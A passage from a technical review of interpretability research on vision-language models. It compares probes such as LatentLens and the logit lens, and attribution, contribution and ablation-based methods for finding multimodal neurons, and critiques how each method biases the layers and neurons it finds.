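The researchers ran nearly three million short image descriptions through each language model and stored token vectors from eight layers. For an image vector at any layer, they looked up the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity. For example, a patch from a tall building matched "stories" in a phrase about a building with many stories. GPT-5 judged whether any of the top five words related to the patch or to something elsewhere in the photo, and it agreed with human annotators 84% of the time.

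The main experiments used the nine pairings of frozen language model and encoder already described. In most pairings, LatentLens produced readable words for 60% to 85% of patches at every layer, including the input. DINOv2, which was trained without text, also did well. A version with a purely linear projection, tested with OLMo and CLIP, scored within 0.2 percentage points of the original.

The best matches for input vectors usually came from the middle of the language model, mostly from layer 8 with OLMo and SigLIP and from layer 16 with Qwen2 and SigLIP. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. It suggests a third possibility besides the two at the start: the projection may skip the words and produce vectors like those the language model would compute from words several layers in.

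Fan and colleagues found support for this in LLaVA-1.5 using a different method. Its projected image vectors are much longer than its word vectors, so anything an early layer adds barely changes their direction. When the researchers shrank the image vectors to a hundredth of their length, the early layers transformed them much as they transform words, and LLaVA became worse at understanding pictures. A retrained version in which the image vectors skipped the early layers and entered at layer 5 averaged 53.3, slightly better than the original's 52.7. Most of the neurons that Schwettmann and colleagues picked out in GPT-J lie in layers 5 to 10, which would be consistent with this, but none of these experiments included GPT-J or BEIT.

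Another of Fan's experiments counts against the idea that neurons turn the picture into words. The team switched off the output of LLaVA's MLPs at the image positions and retrained the model. Its average score fell only from 52.7 to 51.4, although it dropped more on tasks that depend on locating things. Retraining may have let other parts of the model take over, and the MLPs at text positions still worked. Even so, the average should have fallen much further if the neurons at image positions were indispensable for turning pictures into words.

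The high LatentLens figures should be discounted somewhat because all the stored text describes pictures. Even a poor match is likely to be a word like "white" or "tree", which has a fair chance of fitting something in the photo. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of text may influence their results. When they trained the projection on a spatial task instead of captions, with the language model still frozen, the readable share fell from 72.3% to 38.1%, and the top matches had nothing in common with the original ones. Some of the remaining 38.1% may be chance matches. The drop also indicates that much of the resemblance to language comes from training on captions, and that connecting an encoder to a language model isn't enough to produce it.

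### Which disagreements come from the probe?

| Study | Language model | Encoder | Probe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues | GPT-J, frozen | BEIT | Five nearest input tokens | No better than random vectors |
| Verma and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5's, already tuned on images, then fixed or tuned further | CLIP | Trained classifier | Much content that LLaVA fails to name |
| Neo and colleagues | Vicuna, tuned on images | CLIP | Logit lens | Object named at 23.7% of its patches, in late layers |
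| Yu and Ananiadou | Vicuna, tuned on images | CLIP | Rank among input tokens | Colours rank high at the most useful patches |
| Fan and colleagues | Vicuna, tuned on images | CLIP | Five nearest input tokens | Object named at 2% of its patches at the input, 10% after layer 7 |
| Krojer and colleagues | OLMo, LLaMA3 and Qwen2, frozen | CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 | Text vectors in context | Mostly 60% to 85% of patches readable |

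The four studies of LLaVA disagree mostly because they use different probes. Krojer and colleagues also applied LatentLens to LLaVA-1.5 and found more than half of its patches readable, averaged over the layers. In the same model, Fan and colleagues found the object's name at 2% of object patches when they entered the language model. The two studies' standards differ as much as their methods. A patch on a dog's head that decodes to "ear" or "brown" fails a search for "dog" but passes when GPT-5 judges it. Yu and Ananiadou's results fit both studies, since they found colours near the top of the list and animals further down.

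The language model matters too. Krojer and colleagues applied the nearest-token probe to their own frozen models, with the same three encoders and training recipe for each language model. With OLMo, 34% to 62% of patches were readable at the input and beyond, compared with 20% to 50% with LLaMA3 and less than 20% with Qwen2. A researcher using only this probe would have concluded that the projection produces words in OLMo but not in Qwen2, while LatentLens gives similar results for both.

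GPT-J with BEIT looks more like Qwen2 than OLMo. If it behaved like OLMo, between 12 and 22 of the snowboarder's 35 listed patches should have had at least one fitting word. The lists contain a few loose candidates, such as "attire" and "platform", but not "snow", "slope", "white" or "man". Strict scoring alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the negative result, although this evidence comes from only one photo.

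Freezing the language model is probably not the reason, because Krojer's frozen OLMo was readable and unfreezing it added only 5.5 points under LatentLens. Linear projections and encoders trained without text are not obstacles in general either. The remaining explanations are something particular to GPT-J's input table or to BEIT, which produced by far the weakest captions of LiMBeR's trained encoders.

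So Schwettmann and colleagues are still right that, in their system, the input tokens nearest to the projected vectors don't describe the picture. Their broader conclusion, that translation between images and language happens inside GPT-J, is less secure, because the projected vectors could already resemble GPT-J's middle-layer vectors for the right words. Running LatentLens on LiMBeR would test this. For a model of about this size, encoding the three million descriptions takes around two hours of GPU time.

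## How are the neurons found, and do they match what is in the picture?

When GPT-J captions a picture, only some of its neurons will matter for a given word, such as "horse". To find them, Schwettmann and colleagues estimated the effect of every MLP neuron at every image patch at once. Switching them off one at a time would be slow, because GPT-J has 458,752 MLP neurons and each takes a separate value at each of the 196 patches, which makes about 90 million neuron-patch pairs to test.

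### The attribution score

GPT-J first writes a caption for the picture at temperature zero, so it always picks the most probable next token. The first noun in the caption, $c$, is the word to explain, even if it is wrong. If GPT-J spells the noun with several tokens, $c$ is the first of them. The team chose the first noun because few caption words come before it, which leaves the picture as the main influence.

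Write $Z$ for a neuron's value at one patch before GELU, so that its activation is $A = \mathrm{GELU}(Z)$, and $y_c$ for the logit of $c$ at the step where GPT-J writes the noun. The attribution score is

$$g = Z \, \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z}.$$

The second factor, the gradient, is the rate at which the logit changes with $Z$. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron at every patch. The team then ranks the neurons by $g$ and keeps the top 100 for each picture.

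To see why this product is a sensible measure, hold everything else in the network fixed and treat $y_c$ as a function of $Z$ alone. Taylor's theorem gives

$$y_c(0) = y_c(Z) - Z\, y_c'(Z) + \tfrac{1}{2} Z^2\, y_c''(Z) - \dots$$

Dropping the terms with second and higher derivatives and rearranging,

$$y_c(Z) - y_c(0) \approx Z\, y_c'(Z) = g.$$

The left-hand side is how much the logit of $c$ would fall if $Z$ were zero. Since $\mathrm{GELU}(0) = 0$, setting $Z$ to zero switches the neuron off at that patch. So $g$ estimates the effect of this ablation without running it. The estimate is good if the logit is nearly linear between $Z$ and zero, and the main error is the term with $\tfrac{1}{2}Z^2$. Schwettmann and colleagues call the score a rough heuristic.

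### Where the estimate goes wrong

Suppose each unit of a neuron's activation adds 1 to the logit for "horse". Switching off the neuron when its activation is $A$ then lowers that logit by $A$. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines the function as $\mathrm{GELU}(Z) = Z\,\Phi(Z)$, where $\Phi(Z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $Z$. Its slope is $\Phi(Z) + Z\varphi(Z)$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density.

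| $Z$ | Slope of GELU | Estimated loss, $g$ | True loss, $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.01 | 3.04 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| −1 | −0.08 | 0.08 | −0.16 |
| −2 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.05 |

The estimate is almost exact for a strongly active neuron, but it is 29% too high at $Z = 1$ and has the wrong sign at $Z = -1$. GELU is slightly below zero for negative inputs, so at $Z = -1$ the neuron lowers the logit by 0.16, and switching it off would make "horse" more likely. But GELU also slopes downwards there, and multiplying the negative $Z$ by the negative slope gives a positive estimate.

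The score has the wrong sign whenever $Z$ is below about −0.75, so a neuron could be ranked as promoting "horse" when it slightly suppresses it. The effect is limited, because in this example the false score never exceeds about 0.2, while a strongly active neuron scores 3. Using $A$ and the gradient with respect to $A$ would remove the error here.

In a real network, the layers after the neuron are a bigger problem than the neuron's own curve. Suppose a neuron with an activation of 3 affects the logit only through one neuron in a later layer, whose input is that activation minus 2. The later neuron's input is 1 and its slope there is 1.08, so the score, computed from $A$ this time, is about 3.25. Switching the early neuron off moves the later neuron's input from 1 to −2 and its output from 0.84 to −0.05. The true loss is therefore 0.89, and the score is more than three times that, with none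 of the error coming from the early neuron's own curve.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied this kind of estimate in five families of language models and concluded that most of the error does come from the rest of the network. The curvature they measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting only for the component's own curvature made the estimates worse. Their experiments swapped one input for a matched one instead of setting neurons to zero, but the same expansion applies to zeroing, with a change of $-Z$.

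*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared first-order estimates with measured effects for the connections inside a model and found an $R^2$ of only 0.27, with estimates about twice as large as they should have been. Estimates can also be too low. *AtP* (2024) describes how effects that travel by different routes can cancel in the gradient, which leaves an important unit with a score near zero. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) points out that when a gradient flows through later MLPs, the same effect can be attributed to both an early neuron and the later neuron it drives. Two neurons in a top-100 list may therefore be scored for the same contribution towards "horse".

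I expect these errors to affect the size of a score more than the usefulness of the list. They can let in irrelevant neurons and lose relevant ones, but there is no obvious reason they would favour neurons whose words happen to fit the photo. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, including Schwettmann, 2026) has since used a more robust version of the score, which takes the activation after the non-linear curve and treats the later non-linear steps as fixed multipliers. In a test of subject-verb agreement on Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons chosen this way reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form.

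The scores in GPT-J are also very small. Schwettmann and colleagues list the top 20 neuron-patch pairs for each of seven photos, and the highest score in any list is 0.0214. Taken at face value, that score raises the odds of the noun by about 2%. The 20 scores for that photo add up to 0.155, which would raise the odds by about 17%. No neuron at a single patch has nearly enough effect to determine the caption, so ablation experiments have to switch off many neurons together to change it.

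### From weights to words

The attribution score picks out neurons but doesn't show what they do. To find out, the team multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix, as Geva and colleagues had done for text models, and took the ten tokens with the highest logits. This step doesn't use the picture, so a neuron's list is the same for every photo.

In the table, L14.u2019 means neuron 2019 in layer 14. The last column gives the number of example photos, out of seven, for which the neuron is in the top 20.

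| Neuron | Some of its top tokens | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| L14.u2019 | horses, racing, ponies, ridden | 0 |
| L12.u9058 | swimming, swim, fishes, water | 1 |
| L8.u14504 | upstairs, homeowners, apartments, houses | 1 |
| L5.u6930 | rivers, river, waters, waterways | 1 |
| L10.u927 | onds, rog, lys, arrow | 3 |
| L9.u15864 | lihood, Advertisements, strings of punctuation | 5 |

The team's opening example is L14.u2019, a neuron that responds to horses. L12.u9058, the water neuron, has the highest score for one of the seven photos. L8.u14504 appears five times in its photo's list of 20, each time at a different patch.

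The last two rows are much less appealing, and many neurons are like them. To remove these, Schwettmann and colleagues keep a neuron only if at least seven of its ten tokens are English dictionary words of three letters or more. About half of the high-scoring neurons pass, and the team calls these interpretable.

That name overstates what the filter checks, which is whether tokens are words, not whether they are related. L9.u5970, whose top five tokens are "construct", "performance", "global", "competing" and "transact", has a good chance of passing. The filter doesn't use the picture, though, so it can't create a match between the picture and the words. Without a pass rate for randomly chosen neurons, we can't tell whether high-scoring neurons are any more readable than the others in GPT-J.

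A neuron might fail because it is unrelated to the picture or because the unembedding decoded it incorrectly. The second explanation is a serious possibility in early layers. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) examined features (learned directions in a model's internal vectors) in two Gemma-2 models. The unembedding turned close to zero percent of them into a coherent group of tokens in the first layers, rising to over 50% at the last. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) notes that the unembedding extracts little from the middle layers of GPT-Neo, EleutherAI's predecessor to GPT-J.

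An unsuitable unembedding can easily make a meaningful neuron decode to nonsense, but it is unlikely to make a meaningless one decode to "rivers", "river", "River", "waters" and "waterways" by accident, given 50,257 tokens to choose from. So a readable list is good evidence that a neuron is meaningful, even in layer 5, while an unreadable list alone is only weak evidence that it is meaningless.

One of the unreadable neurons, L9.u15864, makes the top 20 for five of the seven photos, although the readable neurons ranked near it promote words for sports, food or rivers depending on the photo. A neuron that helps produce so many different nouns probably does something general, such as making a noun more likely or marking the start of a caption. Neurons like this aren't evidence against a horse neuron, but they do show that a high attribution score isn't enough to make a neuron multimodal.

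Readable neurons can mislead too, because their top ten tokens may cover only part of what they do. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split the weights of individual neurons in Llama and Gemma models into several directions, each linked to its own group of words. Removing one direction selectively disabled one part of the neuron's behaviour. They also tried the simpler method of reading a neuron's top tokens, masking them and reading the next ones, but the resulting groups did no better than chance at predicting what activates the neuron.

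### Why layers 5 to 10?

Schwettmann and colleagues counted the distinct neurons among the top 100 for each photo in COCO's validation set. Most are in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28, as are 106 of the 140 entries in the seven example lists. The team infers that the translation from picture to language happens fairly early, and notes that earlier research also traced a model's recall of facts to MLPs in early layers.

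However, the method favours early layers because it scores neurons only at the image patches. Later neurons have fewer attention layers after them to carry their output to the caption. The ranking also leaves out late neurons that act at the text position where GPT-J predicts the noun. Double counting early neurons and the later ones they drive also favours early layers. So neurons at image positions have most of their estimated effect in layers 5 to 10, but those may not be the layers where GPT-J selects "horse".

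Two studies that looked for a resemblance between images and text inside the model found it in later layers. In *Line of Sight* (2025), human raters looked at the texts and images that most activated individual neurons in a vision-language model, and were more likely to call a neuron multimodal if it came from a later layer. Venhoff and colleagues found that image vectors in their frozen Gemma model come to resemble the model's text features in the middle to later layers. Neither study used GPT-J, and they also used different criteria, since a neuron in layer 6 can affect a caption without showing this kind of resemblance.

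### Do the words fit the photo?

For each of 1,000 random COCO photos, the team used CLIPScore to compare the words of the top-scoring neurons with the photo, and BERTScore to compare them with five human captions. They included only neurons that passed the filter. As a baseline, they shuffled the pairings so that each photo got the neurons of another photo.

| Text | CLIPScore | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
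| Neurons from another photo | 21.74 | .3627 |
| Neurons from the same photo | 23.43 | .3848 |
| GPT-J's caption | 23.62 | .5251 |

The neurons from the right photo do better on both measures, and with 1,000 photos, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Their CLIPScore is close to the caption's, and the paper describes them as competitive with the caption. Their lower BERTScore is expected because that measure penalises lists.

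But the comparison with the caption favors the neurons. For each photo, the team scored one caption from GPT-J and dozens of neurons, and recorded only the highest neuron score. The shuffled neurons seem to have had the same advantage, since their score of 21.74 is well above the 19.2 for tokens nearest to random vectors. The shuffled row is therefore the right comparison, and the gap is 1.69 points.

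Nouns that people used for the same kind of photo scored 27.89 and .4470. On both measures, even the best neuron in each photo covers only about a quarter of the distance from a shuffled list to words known to be correct. Because the table uses only the maximum for each photo, it doesn't show how well a typical high-scoring neuron fits, though this doesn't undermine the claim that most photos have some neuron with fitting words.

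This match may also be partly circular. The attribution score selects neurons for their effect on the caption's noun. Neurons that support "horse" might be expected to have horse-related output weights, and captions that contain "horse" tend to belong to photos of horses. This could produce much of the match even if the neurons fired equally strongly at every photo. Ruling that out requires checking when and where the neurons fire.

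### Many neurons at one patch

The seven example lists also give the patch that produced each neuron's score. Surprisingly, in five of the seven photos, a single patch out of 196 accounts for more than half of the top 20 entries. In the most extreme case, a photo whose neurons mostly promote words for cars and trucks, one patch accounts for 19 of the 20.

This is probably because the gradient at a patch depends on how strongly later attention layers draw on that patch. If most of the information used to write the caption comes from one patch, every neuron active there gets a large score. The 19 entries are then more like repeated measurements of one vector than separate detections of a car.

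For another photo, the four highest scores all come from patch 119, near the centre, and belong to neurons that promote words for mammals, birds, aircraft and boats. They can't all describe what is there, yet all four have a positive score for the same noun. Perhaps the patch vector holds only coarse information and activates the neurons for everything roughly compatible with it, which would also explain why BEIT's captions often name something related to the right thing.

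The words can still be correct. One patch can also hold information about a whole object, because BEIT mixes information between patches before it outputs their vectors. But the lists of top scores are poor evidence that the neurons track an object's outline, so that claim needs a separate test.

### Do the neurons fire in the right place?

For that test, the team adapted the method of *Network Dissection* (2017), which compares the area where a unit is active with the area that people have labelled. They computed a neuron's activation at all 196 patches, arranged the values in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarged it smoothly to the size of the image. They kept the part above the 95th percentile as a mask, $M$, and compared it with COCO's outline of the object, $O$:

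$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap O|}{|M \cup O|}.$$

This ratio, the intersection over union, is 0 if the areas don't touch and 1 if they coincide. The team used 12 COCO categories and photos with a single labelled object. In all 12 categories, the high-scoring neurons matched the object better than random neurons from the same layers.

Values for individual neurons vary widely, from .06 to .68 across the eight photos in the supplement, which shows six neurons for each. In half of the photos, none of the six neurons shown scores above .26. The horse neuron, L14.u2019, scores .36 on its photo, while L7.u3273, which promotes "riders" and "rides", scores .53. Averaging the top neurons gives .68 on that photo, higher than any of the six shown.

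*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the original "Network Dissection" for counting a unit as a detector when the overlap is only .04. All 48 of these examples would pass that threshold. It also objects that overlap doesn't show whether a unit contributes to the network's output. That objection is weaker here, because the team selected the neurons for their estimated effect on the caption.

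Low scores may result from the threshold rather than the neurons. Taken literally, a 95th-percentile threshold leaves a mask that covers 5% of the image, or about ten patches. If the object fills a fifth of the photo, even a neuron whose mask lies entirely within the object would score only .25.

"Network Dissection" sets one threshold per unit across a whole collection of images, so a unit's activation can stay below it in most of them. Schwettmann and colleagues appear to set each neuron's threshold separately for each photo. If so, every neuron marks some area of every photo, whether or not its concept is there. The test then shows where a neuron is most active, but not whether it would be less active if the photo had no horse. A neuron that responded to any object standing out from its background would also beat random neurons in all 12 categories.

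### Do they fire for the right pictures?

The team ran another experiment to check whether the procedure was just finding neurons that are active for every image. They chose ten varied classes from ImageNet and took 200 training images of each. For each image they found the top 100 neurons and applied the word filter, and for each class they kept the 20 neurons that appeared for the most images. Then they measured the average activation of these 20 neurons, over all patches, on new images from all ten classes.

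Each of the ten groups was most active on its own class. A group that ignored the content of the images would have had a one in ten chance of this, so the result is strong evidence that the neurons respond to what is in the picture. Because the test used new images, the result also can't be explained by oddities of the 200 images used to pick the neurons. Of the three kinds of evidence, this is the least open to the objection of circularity, because the measurement involves neither the caption nor the decoded words.

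The experiment averages over 20 neurons, which can hide several that aren't selective at all. Because the classes were chosen to be diverse, it also can't distinguish a neuron for horses from one for large animals, or for anything that people ride. With BEIT as the encoder, that is the distinction most in doubt. L6.u11916, one of the top neurons for the photo with the horse neuron, promotes "herd", "racing" and "horses" and overlaps the labelled object with an IoU of .52, but it also has the fifth-highest score for the photo of cars and trucks.

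## Do different search methods find the same neurons?

Schwettmann and colleagues used an attribution score to search GPT-J and found multimodal neurons in layers 5 to 10 of 28. Other researchers have since searched other models with different scores. They found multimodal neurons in the middle of the language model or near its end, mostly in different layers from those in GPT-J. These results may conflict, or the methods may be detecting neurons that process the image at different stages of producing the caption.

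### A score read at the last token

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*, wanted a search that needs no gradients. Their starting point is that the final residual-stream vector at the last token is a sum of the input vector and every layer's output. Multiplying it by the unembedding's row for word $w$ splits the word's logit in the same way:

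$$y_w = u_w \cdot h^0 + \sum_{\ell} u_w \cdot a^{\ell} + \sum_{\ell}\sum_{n} A_n^{\ell}\,(u_w \cdot v_n^{\ell}).$$

As before, the formula ignores normalisation. The last term has one entry for every MLP neuron in the model, and that entry is the contribution score:

$$s_n = A_n\,(u_w \cdot v_n).$$

Pan and colleagues score each neuron by its direct effect, as defined earlier, on each noun in the caption, measured at the last token. A single forward pass gives the scores for every neuron. They call the top-scoring neurons multimodal.

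They drop the attention terms, so they don't count what attention heads add directly to the output. For example, a head can raise the logit for "horse" by copying horse-related information from an image patch straight into the last position, without any neuron at that position getting credit.

The attribution score differs in where it reads and in what it counts. Take the version that uses the activation $A_n$, and let $r_n$ be the rate at which the neuron changes the logit by way of later layers. At the last token,

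$$A_n \frac{\partial y_w}{\partial A_n} = A_n\,(u_w \cdot v_n) + A_n r_n.$$

The contribution score is the first term on the right. In the final layer, $r_n$ is zero, so the two scores are identical. At an image patch, the model predicts no caption word, so the first term is missing and only the effect through later layers remains. Schwettmann and colleagues measured only these indirect effects, while Pan and colleagues measured only direct ones, so their searches could not measure any of the same effects for a given photo.

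Different search methods can still find the same neuron. A neuron's weights are the same at every position, so a "horse" neuron could fire at the patches that show the horse and again at the last token, just before the model writes "horse".

### The comparison on three models

Pan and colleagues ran their search on 1,000 photos from SBU Captions, a collection of over a million captioned photos from Flickr. Of the three vision-language models they used, only InstructBLIP has a frozen language model. Its makers trained a module between that model, Vicuna-7B, and the image encoder. The makers of LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl2 also tuned the language models, which are versions of Llama 2 with 13 and 7 billion weights, respectively. A neuron in those two may therefore respond to pictures because training on pictures changed it.

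For comparison, the team also ranked neurons by their highest attribution score over all patches and, separately, by plain activation at the last token. They took the top ten neurons for each noun, decoded each neuron's ten strongest words and measured how close these were in meaning to the noun, using three automatic metrics, BERTScore, MoverScore and BLEURT.

| Model | Ranked by | BERTScore | MoverScore | BLEURT |
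|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Activation | .236 | .664 | .086 |
| LLaVA | Attribution score | .652 | .678 | .100 |
| LLaVA | Contribution score | .794 | .730 | .214 |
| InstructBLIP | Activation | .626 | .656 | .071 |
| InstructBLIP | Attribution score | .339 | .663 | .089 |
| InstructBLIP | Contribution score | .726 | .706 | .160 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | Activation | .360 | .664 | .068 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | Attribution score | .620 | .675 | .101 |
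| mPLUG-Owl2 | Contribution score | .730 | .715 | .183 |

The contribution score does best in every comparison, but its definition nearly guarantees this. One of its two factors is $u_w \cdot v_n$, the amount by which the neuron's output weights promote the word, and decoding a neuron means sorting all words by that same quantity. A search that prefers neurons whose weights promote "church" will therefore return neurons that decode to "church", whatever their role in processing the image. The attribution score has no such factor at an image patch, so it is more informative when the neurons it selects decode to fitting words.

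The widest gap between the contribution and attribution scores, .726 against .339 in InstructBLIP, also looks like a quirk of BERTScore. Plain activation does nearly twice as well as the attribution score on BERTScore, but slightly worse on the other two measures. In the one InstructBLIP example that Pan and colleagues print, the most active neuron decodes to ":(", ":-)" and ":)". A measure that gives such lists high marks for similarity to a noun isn't much use here. The contribution score still beats the attribution score on MoverScore and BLEURT in all three models, with roughly double the BLEURT result.

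That example is a photo of a church in the snow. In LLaVA, the three neurons with the highest contribution scores are in layers 31, 34 and 39 of 40, and their top words include "church", "religious" and "Bishop". The three with the highest attribution scores are in layers 24, 9 and 20, and their top words include "pill", "bird" and "backwards". The two searches share none of their top three neurons in any of the three models. Attribution does find relevant neurons in mPLUG-Owl2, where one decodes to "snow" and "ice" and another to "church". Several of the other attribution neurons would have failed the word filter that Schwettmann and colleagues applied before judging their own neurons, and Pan and colleagues don't mention using one.

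Most neurons with high contribution scores are in the higher layers, but one of the five shown for a photo of a dog is in layer 6 of LLaVA and decodes to "dogs" and "dog". The score is biased toward late layers because the unembedding decodes output weights best there. An early neuron that writes "horse" in a form that only later layers can use would have a small $u_w \cdot v_n$ and rank low.

### Do the same neurons turn up for another photo?

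A neuron for "church" ought to matter for most photos of churches. To test this, Pan and colleagues took five photos containing the same concept, listed the top 100 neurons for each and counted those that appeared on all five lists. With the contribution score, the share of neurons common to all five lists was over 20% in LLaVA and mostly over 40% in InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2. With the attribution score, it was mainly under 10% in LLaVA, under 30% in InstructBLIP and under 20% in mPLUG-Owl2.

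These overlaps are large, since each list contains only 100 of several hundred thousand neurons. But part of the advantage is again built in. The factor $u_w \cdot v_n$ depends on the word and not on the photo, so it favors the same neurons every time. The context at the last token is also similar each time, because the model is about to produce the same noun, whereas the patches of two church photos can look very different.

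The team also shuffled the order of the image vectors and searched again. More of the original neurons stayed on the list with the contribution score than with the attribution score. Neurons that act after attention has gathered information from the whole picture would be expected to stay. The result is harder to interpret in InstructBLIP, because its 32 image vectors don't correspond to places in the photo.

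Their test of specificity is close to circular. In LLaVA, the best neuron for each photo scored an average of 3.549 for its most related word and .018 for a random word. But the team defined a neuron's related words as those it promotes most, which guaranteed a large gap.

Their heat maps show more about how the two searches are related. The team chose neurons by what they do at the last token, then plotted the same neurons' activity at the image patches. In LLaVA, the neurons for "hat" were most active around the hat and those for "man" around the man. The contribution score doesn't guarantee this, because it isn't calculated from activity at the patches. So at least some late neurons that help produce a word also respond where the object is in the image. However, the evidence is a few example photos, without the comparison against labelled outlines that Schwettmann and colleagues made.

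### Painting the object out

Neither score measures whether a neuron would behave differently if the object weren't there. Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, designed their search to test this. They took a photo of, say, a bear, and used software to paint over the bear with plausible background. They then ran both versions through MiniGPT-4 and compared every neuron's activation at the image positions. A neuron passed if its activation was higher with the bear than without it, by more than a set threshold, at one or more of those positions.

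Some of these neurons might respond to the bear without affecting the caption. To remove them, Sato and Takagi multiplied each activation by the gradient of the logit for "bear" and kept neurons above a second threshold. This product is nearly the attribution score, so their method is in effect the older search plus a requirement that the neuron's activation change when the object is removed. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the same two measures in text models by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient, so a neuron scores highly only if both are large.

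MiniGPT-4's published recipe trains only the connection between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model. Sato and Takagi used the Llama-2-7B version and mention no further training, so its language model was most likely frozen. If so, their model is more like LiMBeR than LLaVA or mPLUG-Owl2 is.

They tested the neurons on 90 photos, three for each of 30 kinds of object. For each photo, they added random noise to the chosen neurons at all image positions and had the model write captions. Suppression is the share of captions for photos of the target object that no longer mention it. Retention is the share of captions for other photos that still mention the object shown. To compare the searches fairly, they took the same number of neurons from each.

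| Neurons chosen by | Suppression | Retention | Where most of them are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution score | .746 | .374 | Earlier layers |
| Contribution score | .372 | .735 | Final layer |
| Painted-out object, then gradient | .771 | .696 | Middle to later layers |

Without noise, suppression would be 0 and retention 1, because the photos were ones whose captions named the object. If noise simply wrecked a fixed share of all captions, the two figures would add up to 1. For the attribution score they add up to 1.12, and for the contribution score to 1.11, so by this test neither finds neurons that are much more important for the target than for anything else. For Sato and Takagi's own search the sum is 1.47. (Their text describes their method as best on both measures, but their table gives the contribution score the higher retention.)

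The figures for the attribution score partly reflect how strong the noise was. Its standard deviation was 40, 80 or 120, while a change in activation of 1 or 2 was usually enough for a neuron to pass the first filter. With noise at the middle level, the attribution neurons for "bear" turned one caption into a long string of the letter R. This counts as successful suppression because the caption doesn't mention a bear. At the highest level, captions of other photos never named their objects. Weaker noise might have shown a more selective effect.

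This was a poor test of the contribution score. The score measures a neuron's direct effect on the next word, but Sato and Takagi computed it at the image positions and averaged over them, and an image position has no direct effect on the caption. The problem is worst in the final layer, where most of the selected neurons were. No attention block remains after that layer to carry their output from the image positions to the text, so noise added there can't change the caption. The suppression of .372 must have come from the minority of neurons in earlier layers, and the high retention mostly reflects noise that had no effect. Neither number is evidence about the neurons that Pan and colleagues found at the last token.

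The attribution score suits this setting and, like Sato and Takagi's search, it uses gradients and is applied at the image positions. Yet it finds early neurons, while their search finds middle to late ones. One explanation is that many early neurons with high attribution scores respond to something other than the object, like the GPT-J neuron that reached the top 20 for five photos out of seven. Another is that activations may be larger in later layers. Sato and Takagi used one threshold for all layers, so larger activations would pass it more easily. They also set the thresholds by hand for each photo, which makes the layer profile less reliable.

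Some of their late neurons decode to words related to the object. Those for "bicycle" in layers 20 to 22 promote "cycle", "Bi", "ride" and "horses", and one for "traffic light" in layer 24 promotes "street". Neo and colleagues found that image patches in LLaVA-1.5 decode to the name of their object mostly in late layers. The late neurons at image positions may be among those that write these names.

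### Direct effect or activation, whichever is larger

Fang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, tried to repair the contribution score's blindness to indirect effects without going back to gradients. Their method, NAM, gives each neuron two numbers. One is its direct effect on the word, which they set to zero unless this is the word that the neuron promotes most. The other is its raw activation, on the reasoning that a very active neuron probably influences later layers too. They convert both into shares of the total over all neurons and keep the larger:

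$$\hat{s}_n = \max\left\{\frac{e^{s_n}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}},\; \frac{e^{A_n}}{\sum_m e^{A_m}}\right\}.$$

Activation is a crude measure of indirect influence because it isn't specific to any word. A neuron that is strongly active for every picture would rank highly for "horse", "dog" and "ship".

The main experiments used GILL, a system that can describe and generate images. Like FROMAGe, which also came from Koh's group, it has a frozen OPT language model. NAM can search for the neurons behind a generated image or a written word, but only the search for written words is relevant here. Fang and colleagues compared NAM with six other scores on 500 COCO photos, measuring how well the decoded words of the neurons each score selected matched the photo and its captions.

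| Score | CLIPScore with the photo | BERTScore with captions |
|---|---|---|
| NAM | .562 | .640 |
| Activation | .556 | .624 |
| Contribution score | .543 | .618 |
| Activation times gradient | .425 | .486 |
| Gradient alone | .378 | .457 |
| Integrated gradients | .239 | .276 |
| Causal effect | .264 | .273 |

NAM's lead over plain activation is smaller than the reported spread of either figure. Plain activation does surprisingly well, given that it came last on BERTScore in two of the three models that Pan and colleagues tested. Differences between the language models may explain the change. OPT's activation function sets negative inputs to zero, whereas neurons in Llama models have a more complicated gated form in which a large activation may mean something different.

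The way Fang and colleagues ran and judged their searches may also explain why measuring causal effects gave the worst neurons. To save computing, they added noise to many neurons at once and divided the change in the output equally among them, so an important neuron gets the same score as an idle one in its group. Like Pan and colleagues, they judged the searches by decoded words, which favours any score that contains the output weights. They acknowledge this connection in passing, when they explain that they left the contribution score out of a table of example neurons because it is, in effect, the quantity they decode.

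NAM's neurons are mostly in the middle and high layers, like those of Pan and colleagues. Surprisingly, the gradient search's neurons are in late layers too. The paper lists six neurons that the gradient search chose for written words, and all six are in layers 26 to 31 of OPT's 32. Fang and colleagues derive their scores from the final vector that the model turns into a word, which implies that they read activations at the last token. If so, the gradient search found early neurons in GPT-J because Schwettmann and colleagues applied it at the image patches, not because gradients inherently favor early layers.

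### Searches since 2025

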